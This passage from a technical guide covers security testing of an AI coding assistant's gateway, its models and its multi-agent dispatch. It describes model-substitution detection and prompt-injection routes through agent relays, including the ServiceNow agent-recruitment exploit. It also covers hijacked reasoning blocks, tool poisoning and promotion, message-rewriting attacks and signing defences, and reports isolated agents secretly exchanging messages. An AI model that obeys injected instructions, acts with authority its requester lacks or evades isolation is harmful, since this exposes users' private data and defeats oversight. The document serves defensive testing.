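| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0.0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

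The test always detected when either of the two weaker models replaced 25% of Astra's answers. When Luna, a model related to Astra, replaced the same share, the test flagged only 4.0% of the simulations.

Counting misses explains most of the gap. The official Astra reference had four misses in 125 answers, so a service needs at least 13 misses for the difference to be significant at the 5% level by Fisher's test. If Luna gets one question in five wrong, replacing a quarter of the answers with Luna's adds about six misses, well short of 13. The official Opus reference had only one miss, so eight misses from a service are enough. This helps explain why the test caught 10% substitutions for Opus more often than for Astra.

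Luna is hard to detect as a substitute for Astra, partly because its knowledge is more recent, so questions about recent events don't expose it. This is a problem for testers because a vendor that wants to avoid complaints seems likely to choose a cheaper model from the same family.

When the mixture contained only official answers, the test flagged none of the simulations. But the simulations reused the same two collections of official answers, so they can't establish a general false alarm rate. The detection rates are probably too high, because Wu and colleagues chose the questions using the same substitute answers that went into the mixtures.

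### Price, disabled tools and extra tokens

Ten of the 20 services charged less than the official price. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of those ten for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price were unrelated to flagging, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Wu and colleagues added a stricter count after the first result missed the threshold. It gave seven against one and a p-value of 0.02, but they warn against treating it as stronger evidence. They also didn't choose the services at random, and they enlarged the sample after seeing results from a pilot of low-price services. A link between low prices and worse answers is plausible, but the company shouldn't rely on price in either direction. Zhang and colleagues found that price did not predict accuracy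 loss on shadow APIs.

In the first round, four services also returned tool calls for requests that had explicitly disabled tools. One service returned 24 of the 30 calls, and the official services returned none. The calls named a dummy tool, and the researchers didn't execute them. A gateway could have added the calls, or the model could have ignored the restriction. The same study confirmed no injected code in 3,332 responses, so a tester who looked only for malicious commands would have missed these calls. The coding assistant's client should reject any tool call that the request didn't permit.

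Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. For one question, the official count was 36 tokens, while two services reported 4,416. Wu and colleagues could check the bill at only one of the five, where the account balance fell by $1.2011. That amount matched the reported tokens at the listed prices, so the customer paid for the extra tokens.

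The extra charge was small. Most of the surplus was cached tokens, which this service sold for $0.15 per million on Astra. At that price, 4,224 extra tokens per request cost about $0.63 per thousand requests. The source of the tokens matters more than the charge, because a surplus of fixed size could come from a hidden system prompt that changes the model's answers or merely from false accounting.

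### Two weeks later

Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 pairs, with fresh official answers. They flagged nine pairs in both rounds and 19 in neither. The result changed for the other seven, with five pairs losing their flag and two gaining one.

Some of these changes were probably noise. Three of the five lost flags were based on differences below nine percentage points, and the official Astra service's accuracy varied between 95.2% and 99.2% across collections. Wu and colleagues didn't retest the official services against each other on the same schedule, so nobody knows how many flags would have changed even if no service had changed.

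One service that charged the official price was slightly more accurate than official Astra in the first round but 24.8 points less accurate in the second, a change too large to dismiss as noise. When asked the same question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered that the prize had not yet been awarded. This pattern fits a gateway that sends some of its traffic to an older model. A company that tested the service only once, in early October, would have approved it.

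### Innocent explanations

A real difference in accuracy can have causes other than substitution, and a tester should exclude these before accusing a vendor.

Changed system instructions may explain many of Wu and colleagues' results. Five of the six services they flagged in both rounds were the ones with more than 4,000 surplus tokens. In an early pilot, the researchers had told Opus to refuse explicitly when it didn't know an answer, and removing that instruction raised its score from 6 to 20 out of 40. A hidden prompt could therefore lower accuracy without any change of model, though one service had surplus tokens for Astra in the second round and lost no accuracy. Comparing input-token counts with those of the official service is an easy way to look for added instructions.

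Instructions can also make a model refuse more often. In the second round, one service's Opus refused 29 of 135 harmless requests, compared with one on the official service. When Wu and colleagues left out the refusals, they no longer found a difference.

Different settings can make the right model perform badly. Zhang and colleagues matched Gemini 2.5 Flash to its official fingerprint on all three shadow APIs, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.8% to about 37%. They suspect that the services had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money. That isn't model substitution, though a customer who paid for the full model might still object. A tester can request the same reasoning effort from both services but can't confirm that the gateway passes the setting on.

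If a gateway caches an answer and returns it each time someone repeats the question, five trials amount to one, and a single mistake counts five times. Two such mistakes would add ten misses, enough to flag the gateway against the official Opus reference. Lin and colleagues left at least two hours between repeats of a question when they collected official answers. A tester should also check whether repeated answers are identical word for word.

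The service the customer bought may include a disclosed fallback to another model. The tester should read the terms, switch fallbacks off where possible, and repeat the test at a quiet time of day, when overload is less likely to trigger one.

### Other ways to compare models

Wu and colleagues' method requires questions with known answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) avoids this by comparing the text that two sources produce. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from both sources and counts how often two answers have the same character in the same position. If answers from one source match each other more closely than they match answers from the other source, the sources probably differ.

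With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, this test detected every swap between unrelated models. It was weaker within a family, detecting a swap between two sizes of Llama 3.1 about 75% of the time. It also reacts to quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory), so a positive result doesn't establish that somebody swapped the model. Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 commercial Llama services in summer 2024, and some differed from the published model by as much as a different model would.

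Fingerprinting tools try to identify which model answered. LLMmap, the tool Zhang and colleagues used, sends a fixed set of queries and finds the closest match in a database of known models. For 11 of the 24 model endpoints they audited, the closest match was not the advertised model.

Some of those matches are hard to believe. LLMmap identified the model behind two shadow APIs advertising GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet both APIs scored within eight percentage points of official GPT-5 on competition mathematics, which a model that small almost certainly couldn't do. In two other cases, the closest match was a more expensive model than the advertised one, which a cheating vendor would have no reason to supply. The fingerprints are better evidence that an API differs from the official one than of which model is answering.

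*KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, including questions that the model always gets wrong in the same way. For example, if the official model always dates a town's founding to 1871 when the true date is 1874, a correct answer from a service that claims to run the same model is evidence against that claim.

The test detected all 155 substitutions in an experiment with 16 models and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. With so few honest comparisons, that result is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 17%. In the field, the test flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, excluding the cost of preparing the questions.

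Most methods only give a yes or no, as *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) points out, while a customer may want to know what share of requests went elsewhere. Fang and colleagues estimate that share as:

π ≈ d / g

Here d is how much more often the gateway's answers disagree with the reference than the official service's repeated answers do, and g is the same excess for a service that uses only the substitute. If d is 6 percentage points and g is 40, the ratio d/g implies that about 15% of requests went to the substitute. If the substitute was more similar to the promised model and g was 20, the same d would imply 30%. The tester therefore has to guess which model was substituted to calculate the share. In simulations with two rounds of questions, Fang and colleagues' method detected substitution of 15% of requests 95% of the time.

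GateScope, by Lin and colleagues, sends a gateway 55 questions and asks for the reasoning in a fixed format. It trains a classifier to recognize each model from features such as the number of steps and the length of the reply. In an audit of ten gateways, the classifier recognized only 13% of the responses that one gateway sold as GPT-5 as coming from that model, compared with 97% on the official service.

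GateScope also runs a 25-turn conversation and checks at the end whether the model can still recall an early fact, which can expose a gateway that drops part of the conversation. Official GPT-4o passed the final check in all five runs, while one gateway passed in two. The check is useless for some models, because even official GPT-4o mini passed in only two of five runs. GateScope's billing test found a gateway that charged 62.8% more than its own prices implied. Response times also varied, but Lin and colleagues treat delay as weak evidence because network traffic and busy servers can cause it too.

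| Method | Access needed | Performance on known cases | How a gateway could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy comparison (Wu and colleagues) | Official service, and questions that cheaper models fail | Caught every 25% substitution by two weak models, but 4.0% with Luna for Astra | Use a closely related model |
| Model equality testing | Samples from the official service or a trusted copy | Missed 18.7% of substitutions in Zhang and colleagues' trial, with 4.7% false alarms | Use a model that imitates the original closely |
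| Fingerprints (LLMmap) | Recorded answers from every model it should recognize | Missed 5% in the same trial, with 3% false alarms | Recognize the fixed queries, or train a cheap model to imitate the fingerprint |
| Knowledge-boundary questions (Fang and colleagues) | Official service | Caught 155 of 155, with no false alarms in 16 | Substitute only for certain accounts or at certain times |
| GateScope | Recorded answers from each official model | Average F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, of 0.968 out of 1 | Recognize the published questions and format |

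None of these methods requires the gateway's cooperation or access to the model's weights. Their performance figures come from different models and kinds of substitution, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A gateway can defeat all five by detecting test questions and sending them to the real model while sending everything else to a cheap one. Asking more questions doesn't help if the gateway detects all of them. The main advantage of Fang and colleagues' approach is that it uses new questions that look like ordinary work, which are harder to detect than questions from a published list.

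### Running the test on the company's gateway

The company can make its test hard to spot by taking questions from its own work. It needs coding problems that have checkable answers and that the official model solves but cheaper models, including the same provider's, usually fail. The tester mixes these problems into normal traffic from developers' accounts during working hours and sends the same problems directly to the provider that day.

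The tester should set the threshold for a flag before collecting any answers. Comparing two sets of official answers gives a rough idea of how often the test raises a flag when nothing has changed. If the test flags the gateway, the tester repeats it under the same conditions, then checks token counts, refusals, settings and the vendor's terms before asking the vendor for an explanation.

The whole test needs repeating every few weeks because services can change that quickly. If the test finds no difference, the report should state which substitute models the test could have detected and how large a substitution it would have needed to detect them. Proving which model answered would require attestation or a signature from the provider.

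## Testing dispatch between agents and tools

Even if the gateway forwards everything unchanged and the promised model answers, a command still has to reach the agent or tool that will carry it out. Suppose the company has just complicated this step by adding an orchestrator that divides work among three agents. A reader agent reads bug reports from the public, a repository agent opens private files and can post replies on the public bug tracker, and a test agent runs the tests.

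The new design relies on three more assumptions:

- A message from another agent in the system is legitimate.
- The orchestrator picks an agent or tool on merit.
- The chosen agent or tool acts only with the authority of the person who made the original request.

### How a stranger's sentence becomes an order

A developer asks the assistant to sort the day's bug reports. In one of them, a stranger has written that nobody can classify the fault without seeing the company's private settings file.

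1. The orchestrator gives the report to the reader agent.
2. The reader agent summarizes it and adds that the settings file is needed.
3. The orchestrator receives the summary as a progress report from one of its own agents and looks for an agent that can fetch the file.
4. It orders the repository agent to attach the file to the bug report.
5. The repository agent, which has the developer's permissions, opens the file and posts it where the stranger can read it.

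At step 2, the sentence from the stranger's bug report becomes an instruction in a message from the reader agent, and the message doesn't record who first asked for the file. The repository agent never sees the bug report, so a filter that checks the documents it reads would have nothing to inspect.

The repository agent is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it uses the developer's permissions to do what a stranger wants. If it had only the stranger's permissions, it couldn't have opened the file.

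Signed messages wouldn't prevent this. A signature would prove that the reader agent wrote the summary, which it did.

A strict rule would prevent this by letting the assistant keep only the permissions that the developer and the stranger share once it had read the report. But then reading any web page would limit the assistant to the permissions the developer shares with the page's author, and it could hardly do any work. A usable system has to check with the developer at the right moments or track which parts of a task came from the stranger.

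### Agents that are safe on their own

Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025) demonstrates attacks that manipulate the control flow between agents, meaning which agent acts next and what it does. In the security firm's example, a research assistant retrieves a malicious web page, and the attacker can then run any code on the user's machine.

Researchers who attacked several multi-agent frameworks in March 2025 also managed to run malicious code on the user's device. Their attacks worked even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection and refused to perform harmful actions, so testing agents one at a time can't show that a system is safe.

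To measure how much trust agents place in each other, the tester can deliver the same harmless instruction, such as creating an empty marker file, by two routes. In half of the runs, the repository agent reads the instruction in a document. In the other half, the reader agent reads the document and the orchestrator passes the result to the repository agent. If the repository agent creates the file in 2 of 50 direct runs and 30 of 50 relayed runs, most of the weakness comes from the relay, and a better filter on the repository agent's documents would fix little.

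### Rewriting messages between agents

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can read and rewrite the messages sent to one agent. The attacker can't change the agents, their tools or any other messages. In the company's system, the gateway's operator has this access, because a message to an agent becomes part of its prompt, which passes through the gateway.

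The experiments connected small teams of GPT-4o agents in four ways. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a tree, pairs of agents discuss a task and report to a parent agent. In a complete network, every agent can message every other, and in a random network, the connections change before each task. Another language model intercepted the victim agent's messages and adjusted its instructions as the conversation developed.

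The attacker had three aims: to change a quiz answer to a letter that wasn't among the options, to add to a program an unrequested function that scans file names, and to make the team refuse to help. The table shows how often each succeeded on AutoGen, one of the two frameworks tested.

| Connection | Wrong letter (biology quiz) | Added function (programming) | Refusal (biology quiz) |
|---|---|---|---|
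| Chain | 93.1% | 95.2% | 96.3% |
| Tree | 40.7% | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Complete | 43.9% | 96.3% | 94.9% |
| Random | 51.5% | 82.6% | 89.2% |

Discussion seems to have helped the agents reject an obviously wrong letter, but it did little against the added function, which is the more worrying result for a coding assistant. He et al. think discussion helped less there because the function doesn't interfere with the code the user asked for.

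The comparison between structures isn't entirely fair because the last agent in a chain submits the answer, whereas in a complete network a separate judge model reads the whole discussion and then decides the answer.

The attack's success rate depended heavily on the attacker's position. On the biology quiz, moving the attack from the second agent to the third in the complete network raised the rate from 43.9% to 95.3%, and moving it from a child to a parent in the tree raised it from 40.7% to 67.4%. The results for Camel, the other framework, are harder to use because the tree and complete-network figures for this quiz are swapped from one table to another.

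The wording of the instructions also mattered. In the complete network, the least persuasive instructions changed 13.6% of quiz answers and the most persuasive changed 43.9%. A tester who tried only one mild wording would have seriously underestimated the risk.

He and colleagues also attacked two existing systems in which agents develop software together. MetaGPT passes work down a chain of agents with job titles such as architect and engineer. The added function appeared in 75.7% to 100% of its programs, depending on the victim agent and the set of tasks. In ChatDev, attacks through the programmer agent succeeded 60.1% to 69.3% of the time, but attacks through the chief executive and chief product officer agents never did.

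They inspected ChatDev's code and attribute these failures to its rules about the goal and output of each phase. They didn't rerun the attack without the rules, so this explanation is unconfirmed. Similar rules are easy to try, though. If the company's reader agent could return only one of five labels for each bug report, it couldn't pass on a request for a settings file.

### Agents that recruited each other at ServiceNow

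ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. Its Now Assist agents can find and recruit one another when one can't finish a task alone. In November 2025, the security firm AppOmni described how an attacker could exploit this feature.

Discovery works if the underlying model supports it, the agents belong to the same team, and each agent is marked discoverable. All three conditions held by default. Agents deployed to the same chat channel joined one team automatically, and publishing an agent made it discoverable. When a task needed another agent, an orchestrator searched the team for the most suitable one.

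Aaron Costello, AppOmni's head of research on hosted software, deployed two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents where only an administrator could use them. One categorized help-desk tickets and the other could read, create and change records. He then created a user who could submit tickets but couldn't read other people's, and planted an instruction in the description of that user's ticket.

When the administrator asked for help with the ticket, the categorizing agent read the description and recruited the record-management agent. That agent opened a ticket the low-privileged user couldn't read and copied its contents into the user's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to email data out of the system and to give a user the administrator role.

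The agents ran with the authority of the person who started the interaction, in this case an administrator. The assumption about authority fails because the instruction to copy the ticket came from someone with far fewer rights.

ServiceNow replied that the system was working as intended and updated its documentation to explain the risks. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" but follows from default settings. ServiceNow's reply is accurate but not very reassuring. According to AppOmni, users often don't realize that the platform has grouped their agents, and an administrator who doesn't know this can't be expected to separate them.

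AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents. Its account is good evidence that the attack can work, but it gives no success rate.

AppOmni recommends supervised mode, in which a person reviews each action before it happens, for any tool that changes records or sends email. The attacks succeeded only when tools ran without supervision, so supervised mode should stop them if the reviewer reads what the agent proposes. AppOmni also recommends putting agents with different duties in separate teams, so that a hijacked agent could recruit only agents with similar duties. Administrators should also check a setting, off by default, that makes all of an agent's tools run unsupervised if any of them does.

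An authority check also depends on knowing who the requester is. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on 30 October 2025 ServiceNow fixed a separate flaw that let someone who hadn't logged in impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. The flaw affected Now Assist AI Agents and another product, according to MITRE's public vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026). Even a system that tracked authority perfectly would have applied the impersonated user's permissions to the attacker's requests.

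### Reasoning blocks that worked in other sessions

A model's own earlier reasoning can also be a false message. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide their models' step-by-step reasoning from customers. They send it to the client as an encrypted block that the client can't read, instead of storing it themselves. The client returns the block with its next request so that the model can read it and continue.

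In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues) showed that, for all three providers, blocks were interchangeable between sessions, users and different models from the same provider. A designer might wrongly assume that a block works only in the session and account that produced it.

One consequence was a loss of privacy. Developers often publish records of their agents' sessions without knowing what the encrypted blocks contain. From 315,320 published blocks, the researchers recovered 182 credentials (about one per 1,700 blocks) and 367 pieces of personal information. In real user sessions, 64 of the sensitive items appeared nowhere in the visible conversation, so the people who published those sessions couldn't have removed them by editing the text.

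The other consequence is that a legitimate block containing a planted instruction could enter another user's session, where the model would treat the contents as its own previous reasoning. In a proof of concept, this led a model to write a script that sent the user's data to an outside server. A person reading the conversation would have found no trace of the instruction.

Green had shown in May 2026 that the blocks were portable, but the providers did not at first acknowledge any security implications. All of them did after the later report. Panfilov and colleagues write that their attacks no longer work, largely because providers now check that a block came from the same conversation and model it is being used with.

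The company can test this repair with two accounts of its own. It copies a block from a harmless session on one account into a session on the other, and the provider should reject the block. The company should also delete these blocks from any session record before sharing it.

### Choosing a tool by its description

The orchestrator has to choose tools as well as agents, and it usually knows little about them beyond what their suppliers have written. Under MCP, the standard for connecting outside tools, each server supplies the descriptions of its own tools. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) identifies three pieces of server-controlled text that enter the model's prompt word for word and without checks:

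- the tool's description, which the model uses to plan
- the explanation of the tool's inputs, which it uses to write the command
- the tool's response, which it uses to decide what to do next

The model reads a tool's description before calling it, so a malicious server can influence a session even if the model never calls the server's tool.

A tool description can do harm without containing a hidden instruction. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of attacks on MCP, describes preference manipulation, in which a supplier promotes a tool so strongly that the model picks it over safer or more suitable ones. A scanner that looks for suspicious commands could easily miss this because the text is an ordinary advertisement.

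*ToolTweak* (2025) tested such promotion with an automatic method that repeatedly edited a tool's name and description. The edits raised the share of tasks where agents selected the tool from about 20% to as much as 81%. They transferred well between open and closed models, so an attacker could develop them on an open model and use them against a closed one. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that some edits to a tool's description led GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to use it up to ten times as often as the original. The 81% and the tenfold increase are the largest effects reported, and an average promotional edit would probably do less.

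The assumption that the orchestrator picks on merit is doubtful even without an attacker, because an orchestrator that has only tool descriptions can't compare how well two tools work.

A tester can measure the effect of a promotional description by offering an agent two copies of one harmless program, one described plainly and the other promotionally. The tester also has to vary their order, because agents in the counterfeit-tool trials described earlier strongly favoured whatever was listed first. If neither description nor order mattered, each copy would win about half of the trials. Suppose the promoted copy wins 85 of 100 trials when listed first and 65 of 100 when listed second. It wins 75% overall, so the description adds about 25 percentage points, and the order shifts the result by about 10 points in either direction.

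A clearer description ought to help a good tool, so this result alone isn't a failure. The tester should next make the promoted copy worse, for example by having it give a wrong answer one time in ten. If the orchestrator still prefers that copy after many wrong answers, it isn't choosing between the copies based on how well they work.

*ToolTweak* also tested two defences: rewording the descriptions and filtering out text to which a language model assigns low probability. Both led agents to choose more evenly among similar tools. But *Advertising to Agents* (2026) cites work by Mo and colleagues in which malicious tools with attractive, valid descriptions got past prompt-based defences. Filtering out poor descriptions isn't promising either, since Hasan and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found at least one quality problem in 97.1% of the descriptions of 856 MCP tools.

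If the list of approved tools is short, the company can avoid much of this by writing the tool descriptions itself. Suppliers then can't use the descriptions to promote their tools to the orchestrator, though they still control what their tools return.

Fixed descriptions also help with the assumption in the company's original table that an approved tool still does the same thing. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) points out that MCP cannot pin a description to a version, so a server can behave differently after an audit. The client can save a checksum of each tool's name, description and inputs at approval, and ask for approval again if any of them changes. A checksum won't detect code changes that leave these fields the same, so the tester also needs to rerun the tool in a sandbox and compare its effects.

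Approving tools one by one can also miss attacks that combine them. *MCPThreatHive* describes how individually harmless tools, such as one that reads files and one that sends messages, can leak private data when used together.

### A matrix for messages and authority

The tester can organize the tests in a table by who sends a message, who receives it, whose privileges the receiver uses and where the content came from. The content's origin has its own column because it can differ from the sender, as the bug report showed. The first row contains AppOmni's result, and the others are tests for the company to run.

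| Sender | Receiver | Privilege | Origin of content | Safe result | Observed result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket-categorizing agent | Record-management agent, through the orchestrator | Administrator | Ticket written by a low-privileged user | The restricted ticket stays private, or the administrator has to approve the copy | The agent copied the restricted ticket into the user's own ticket |
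| Reader agent | Orchestrator | Developer | Bug report from the public | The orchestrator adds no new task | To test |
| Orchestrator | Repository agent | Developer | Bug report from the public | Private files stay closed | To test |
| Outside tool | Test agent | Developer | Tool response | The agent runs only the requested tests | To test |

The orchestrator and three agents make 12 pairs of sender and receiver. With two levels of privilege and three origins (the developer, a company file and an outsider), the matrix has 12 × 2 × 3 = 72 combinations. The tester can start with the 12 that combine outside content with the higher privilege.

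Pairs that are never supposed to communicate should stay in the matrix. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages the month before.

For each combination, the tester plants a harmless instruction and puts a canary where only the privileged user can read it. If the canary appears in the low-privileged user's account, the receiver has used authority that the author of the instruction didn't have. The tester should check the logs and the account itself for the canary, because an agent's summary may leave the step out. A control run with the same document but no planted instruction shows whether the agent would have opened the canary anyway.

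A combination that passes twenty runs without a failure could still fail about 14% of the time, so the few that could expose passwords or change live systems need a few hundred runs each.

### Fixing the plan before reading the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design meant to keep any outside text from acting as instructions. CaMeL separates control, meaning which steps to take, from the data those steps process.

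In CaMeL, a privileged model sees the user's request but none of the outside content, and writes a short program for the task. For the bug reports, the program might open each report, get its category and attach the matching label. A second, quarantined model reads the reports and returns the categories, but has no access to tools. The stranger's sentence reaches only the quarantined model, so it can't add a step to the program that opens the settings file.

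Even when the steps are fixed, an attacker can still influence the values they use. Suppose the developer asks the assistant to send a private log to the engineer named in a report, but a stranger may have supplied the engineer's address. CaMeL tags each value with its source and who may see it. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the tags against the company's policies, and it can block the call or ask the developer to approve it. This is less drastic than reducing all of the assistant's permissions to the stranger's, because the restrictions are attached to individual values.

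On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, while an undefended system completed 84%. That net loss, about one in twelve of the tasks the undefended system could do, seems acceptable for an assistant that can reach private files.

The guarantees are only as good as the policies, which somebody has to write and maintain. They also don't ensure that the data is true, so a planted sentence could still cause the quarantined model to label a serious crash as a minor display problem.

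The loss may be larger for a coding assistant. AgentDojo's tasks include email, banking and travel bookings, where the steps are often clear from the request. In debugging, each error message affects what to do next, so a plan written before reading the first one can't cover every possibility. If the privileged model reads the error messages to revise its plan, outside text can again influence which steps the plan contains.

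The company can use different designs for different tasks. It could sort bug reports with a fixed plan and a short list of permitted labels, and leave debugging to a more flexible agent that has no access to live passwords and needs approval to send anything outside the company.

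## Reporting, repairing and retesting

The company's testers now have results for the gateway, the models and the agents, and somebody has to decide what to repair first. That person probably didn't watch the tests, and may work for a vendor that is reluctant to accept the results.

### Stating a finding

A usable finding has five parts, which the table fills in for an invented result from the bug-report test. "The orchestrator is vulnerable to prompt injection" is a poor finding because it omits who could attack, how often the attack works, and how to tell whether a repair has worked.

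| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | An instruction in a public bug report cannot make the repository agent open private files. |
| Attacker position | Anyone who can file a bug report, with no knowledge of the system's internals |
| Evidence | The agent posted a canary from a private file in 9 of 50 runs, and in none of 50 control runs without the planted instruction. |
| Damage | A stranger could read private files in the repository. |
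| Not tested | Reports with attachments, reports in other languages, and sessions longer than 20 turns |

The full report also needs the date, the model versions, the route and the settings, so that others can repeat the test. It should give a confidence interval as well as a rate. Nine runs in 50 is 18%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 31%, so a later result of 12% wouldn't show that anything had improved.

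A report should present as evidence only what the tester observed. When one gateway service disabled three of their keys after safety refusals, Wu and colleagues reported the order of events and recorded the operator's reason as unknown. They also kept all 20 services anonymous, because a difference in behaviour doesn't prove misconduct.

### The same flaw from two positions

Masking five expert routers in DeepSeek-V2-Lite raised its rate of harmful answers from 15% to 79%. The company should first fix the flaw behind the invented bug-report attack, even though that attack works only 18% of the time.

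A tester can judge a flaw's severity by asking what it lets an attacker do that they couldn't do otherwise. Masking gives a host very little extra power, because the host could already swap the whole model. A flaw that lets a stranger read private files by filing a bug report is more severe, because the stranger started with no access.

Sinha and colleagues describe similar criticism of AI security research. Critics say researchers pursue small gains in attack success rate and ignore easier ways to get the same result, such as finding the harmful information with a web search.

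The company's first ranking used the attacker's position only to break ties. Position deserves more weight once there is evidence that an attack works. The position an attacker needs can also change after the report is finished. If somebody finds ordinary text that has the same effect as the masks, any user could exploit the weakness, and the tester would have to raise its severity rating even though the damage was the same.

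### What a clean result can support

Wu and colleagues screened 3,332 responses from gateway services and confirmed no injected code. The true rate could still be above zero. If each response independently had a probability p of containing an injection that the researchers would confirm, the chance of finding none in n responses would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance equal to 5%:

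p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) = 1 − 0.05^(1/3332) ≈ 0.0009, or 0.09%

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer and is easier to remember.

The same formula gives the number of trials a test needs. For a 95% chance of seeing an event at least once, a test needs 299 trials if the event happens in 1% of them, and 2,995 if it happens in 0.1%.

Both calculations assume independent trials, and Wu and colleagues caution that theirs may not be. They sent each service the same 25 prompts twice per model, and the first round covered 19 services. If each service either always injects code or never does, the first round amounts to 19 observations, and the upper limit on the share of services that inject code is about 15%. That limit also assumes a random sample of services, which they didn't have.

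Software flagged 91 gateway responses as suspicious over the two rounds, and human reviewers judged all of them harmless. Nobody knows how many real injections the software would have missed. If it missed half, the upper limit on the true injection rate would double to 0.18%.

Hidden triggers are a worse problem, because more trials may not help. If a share q of the trials meets the trigger, and the failure then happens with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once is:

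1 − (1 − q·p)ⁿ

When q is zero, the result is zero regardless of the number of trials. Wu and colleagues' requests executed no tools and contained no secrets or long conversations, so the 0.09% limit doesn't cover a gateway that misbehaves only when one of these is present.

If the company's own gateway test of 1,800 requests found no failures, that would rule out a failure rate above about 0.17% across the conditions tested. But each combination of conditions had only 60 requests, so the limit for any one combination is about 4.9%. The report should give both figures and list the untested conditions.

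### Rules of engagement and disclosure

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to adopt rules of engagement, a written agreement that ordinary security testers make with the host organization before starting. The host defines the scope, the attackers to imitate and the form of the results. The red team contributes its experience and stays within the agreed limits. The host gives reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith and allows them to publish after a grace period. The two sides agree in advance on who will notify other affected parties.

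Routing makes tests harder to authorize because a request crosses several companies. The coding assistant's owner can authorize tests on its laptops and agents, but not on the gateway vendor's servers. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading model providers often don't protect good-faith security research. The owner should therefore get the vendor's written permission or run only tests that any customer may run. The rules should also name the gateway's operator as a possible attacker, since NIST's list of attacker capabilities doesn't include that position.

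Telling one company about a flaw may not help the others. Researchers once told OpenAI about a way to extract training data, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. Google later released models with the same weakness. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this.

If the evidence points to the gateway's operator, an immediate report could give the operator time to hide what happened. The company should save its logs and replace any exposed passwords before contacting the vendor and the hosts behind it.

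### Least privilege at each hop

A monitor leaves the original assumption in place and adds another one, that somebody will notice a failure in time. A better repair changes the design so that it no longer relies on the assumption.

Least privilege is the easiest repair of this kind because the company can do most of it alone. It can limit the reader agent to fixed labels and the gateway's keys to small sums. It can also run the assistant under a separate account on the laptop, without the developer's saved passwords, and deny the test agent network access unless a test needs it.

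The company can score these changes in its assumption table. The assumption that nobody uses the secrets passing through the gateway scored 3 × 3 = 9. If the only secret within the assistant's reach opens a disposable test database, a thief may still read everything but can steal much less, so the damage falls to 1 and the score to 3.

Some tasks will stop working, and developers will ask for the permissions back. The company also can't withhold the source code from a model that has to edit it, or stop the gateway from altering a command the assistant is allowed to run.

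### Signing the part that runs

A signature from the provider would let the laptop detect an altered command, but it is hard to choose what to sign. Legitimate gateways often reorder a reply's fields or change its spacing, so a signature over the exact bytes would fail verification after harmless changes. Encrypting everything end to end would hide the model's name from the gateway, which needs it for routing.

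In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose signing only the fields that software will execute. Their system, sign-c, first puts the command and its arguments into a standard form, so that harmless reformatting doesn't affect the signature. A small program on the developer's machine checks the signature before the agent acts. The program also keeps a record of which routes require signatures, so a gateway can't get around the check by removing the signature.

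Luo and colleagues replayed 411 altered coding replies, and sign-c rejected them all. It also accepted all 694 genuine replies in a separate test on AgentDojo. It added a median delay of 2.97 milliseconds, compared with nearly 18 seconds for the model's answer. The test of genuine replies covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not replies that a gateway reassembles from a stream or converts between providers' formats. Real gateways do both, so more false rejections are likely in practice.

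The scheme doesn't sign the explanation beside the command, so a gateway could leave a risky command unchanged and rewrite the text that persuades the developer to approve it. The laptop also has to get the provider's public key by a path the gateway doesn't control. The scheme works only if a provider adopts it, and in these experiments the researchers' own gateway software did the signing.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) takes a broader approach by signing the link between a request and its complete response. Gateways sometimes change a message for good reasons, such as removing personal data, so each trusted intermediary can add a signed receipt for its change. For streamed replies, a chain of hashes reveals missing or reordered pieces. If a client marks the signature as required, the service should return an error when it can't provide one.

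Guan cautions that a valid signature doesn't prove which model weights ran or that nobody added a hidden prompt, and that a dishonest signer can sign a false claim. The prototype ran on one machine with a simulated model, so its timings are little evidence of how fast a real service would be.

### An attested gateway, step by step

Signatures don't stop the gateway from reading everything. In the June 2026 paper *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie and colleagues describe AEGIS, a gateway whose operator can't read or alter the traffic. It relies on an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't inspect. The hardware can sign a measurement, a hash of the exact program loaded into the enclave.

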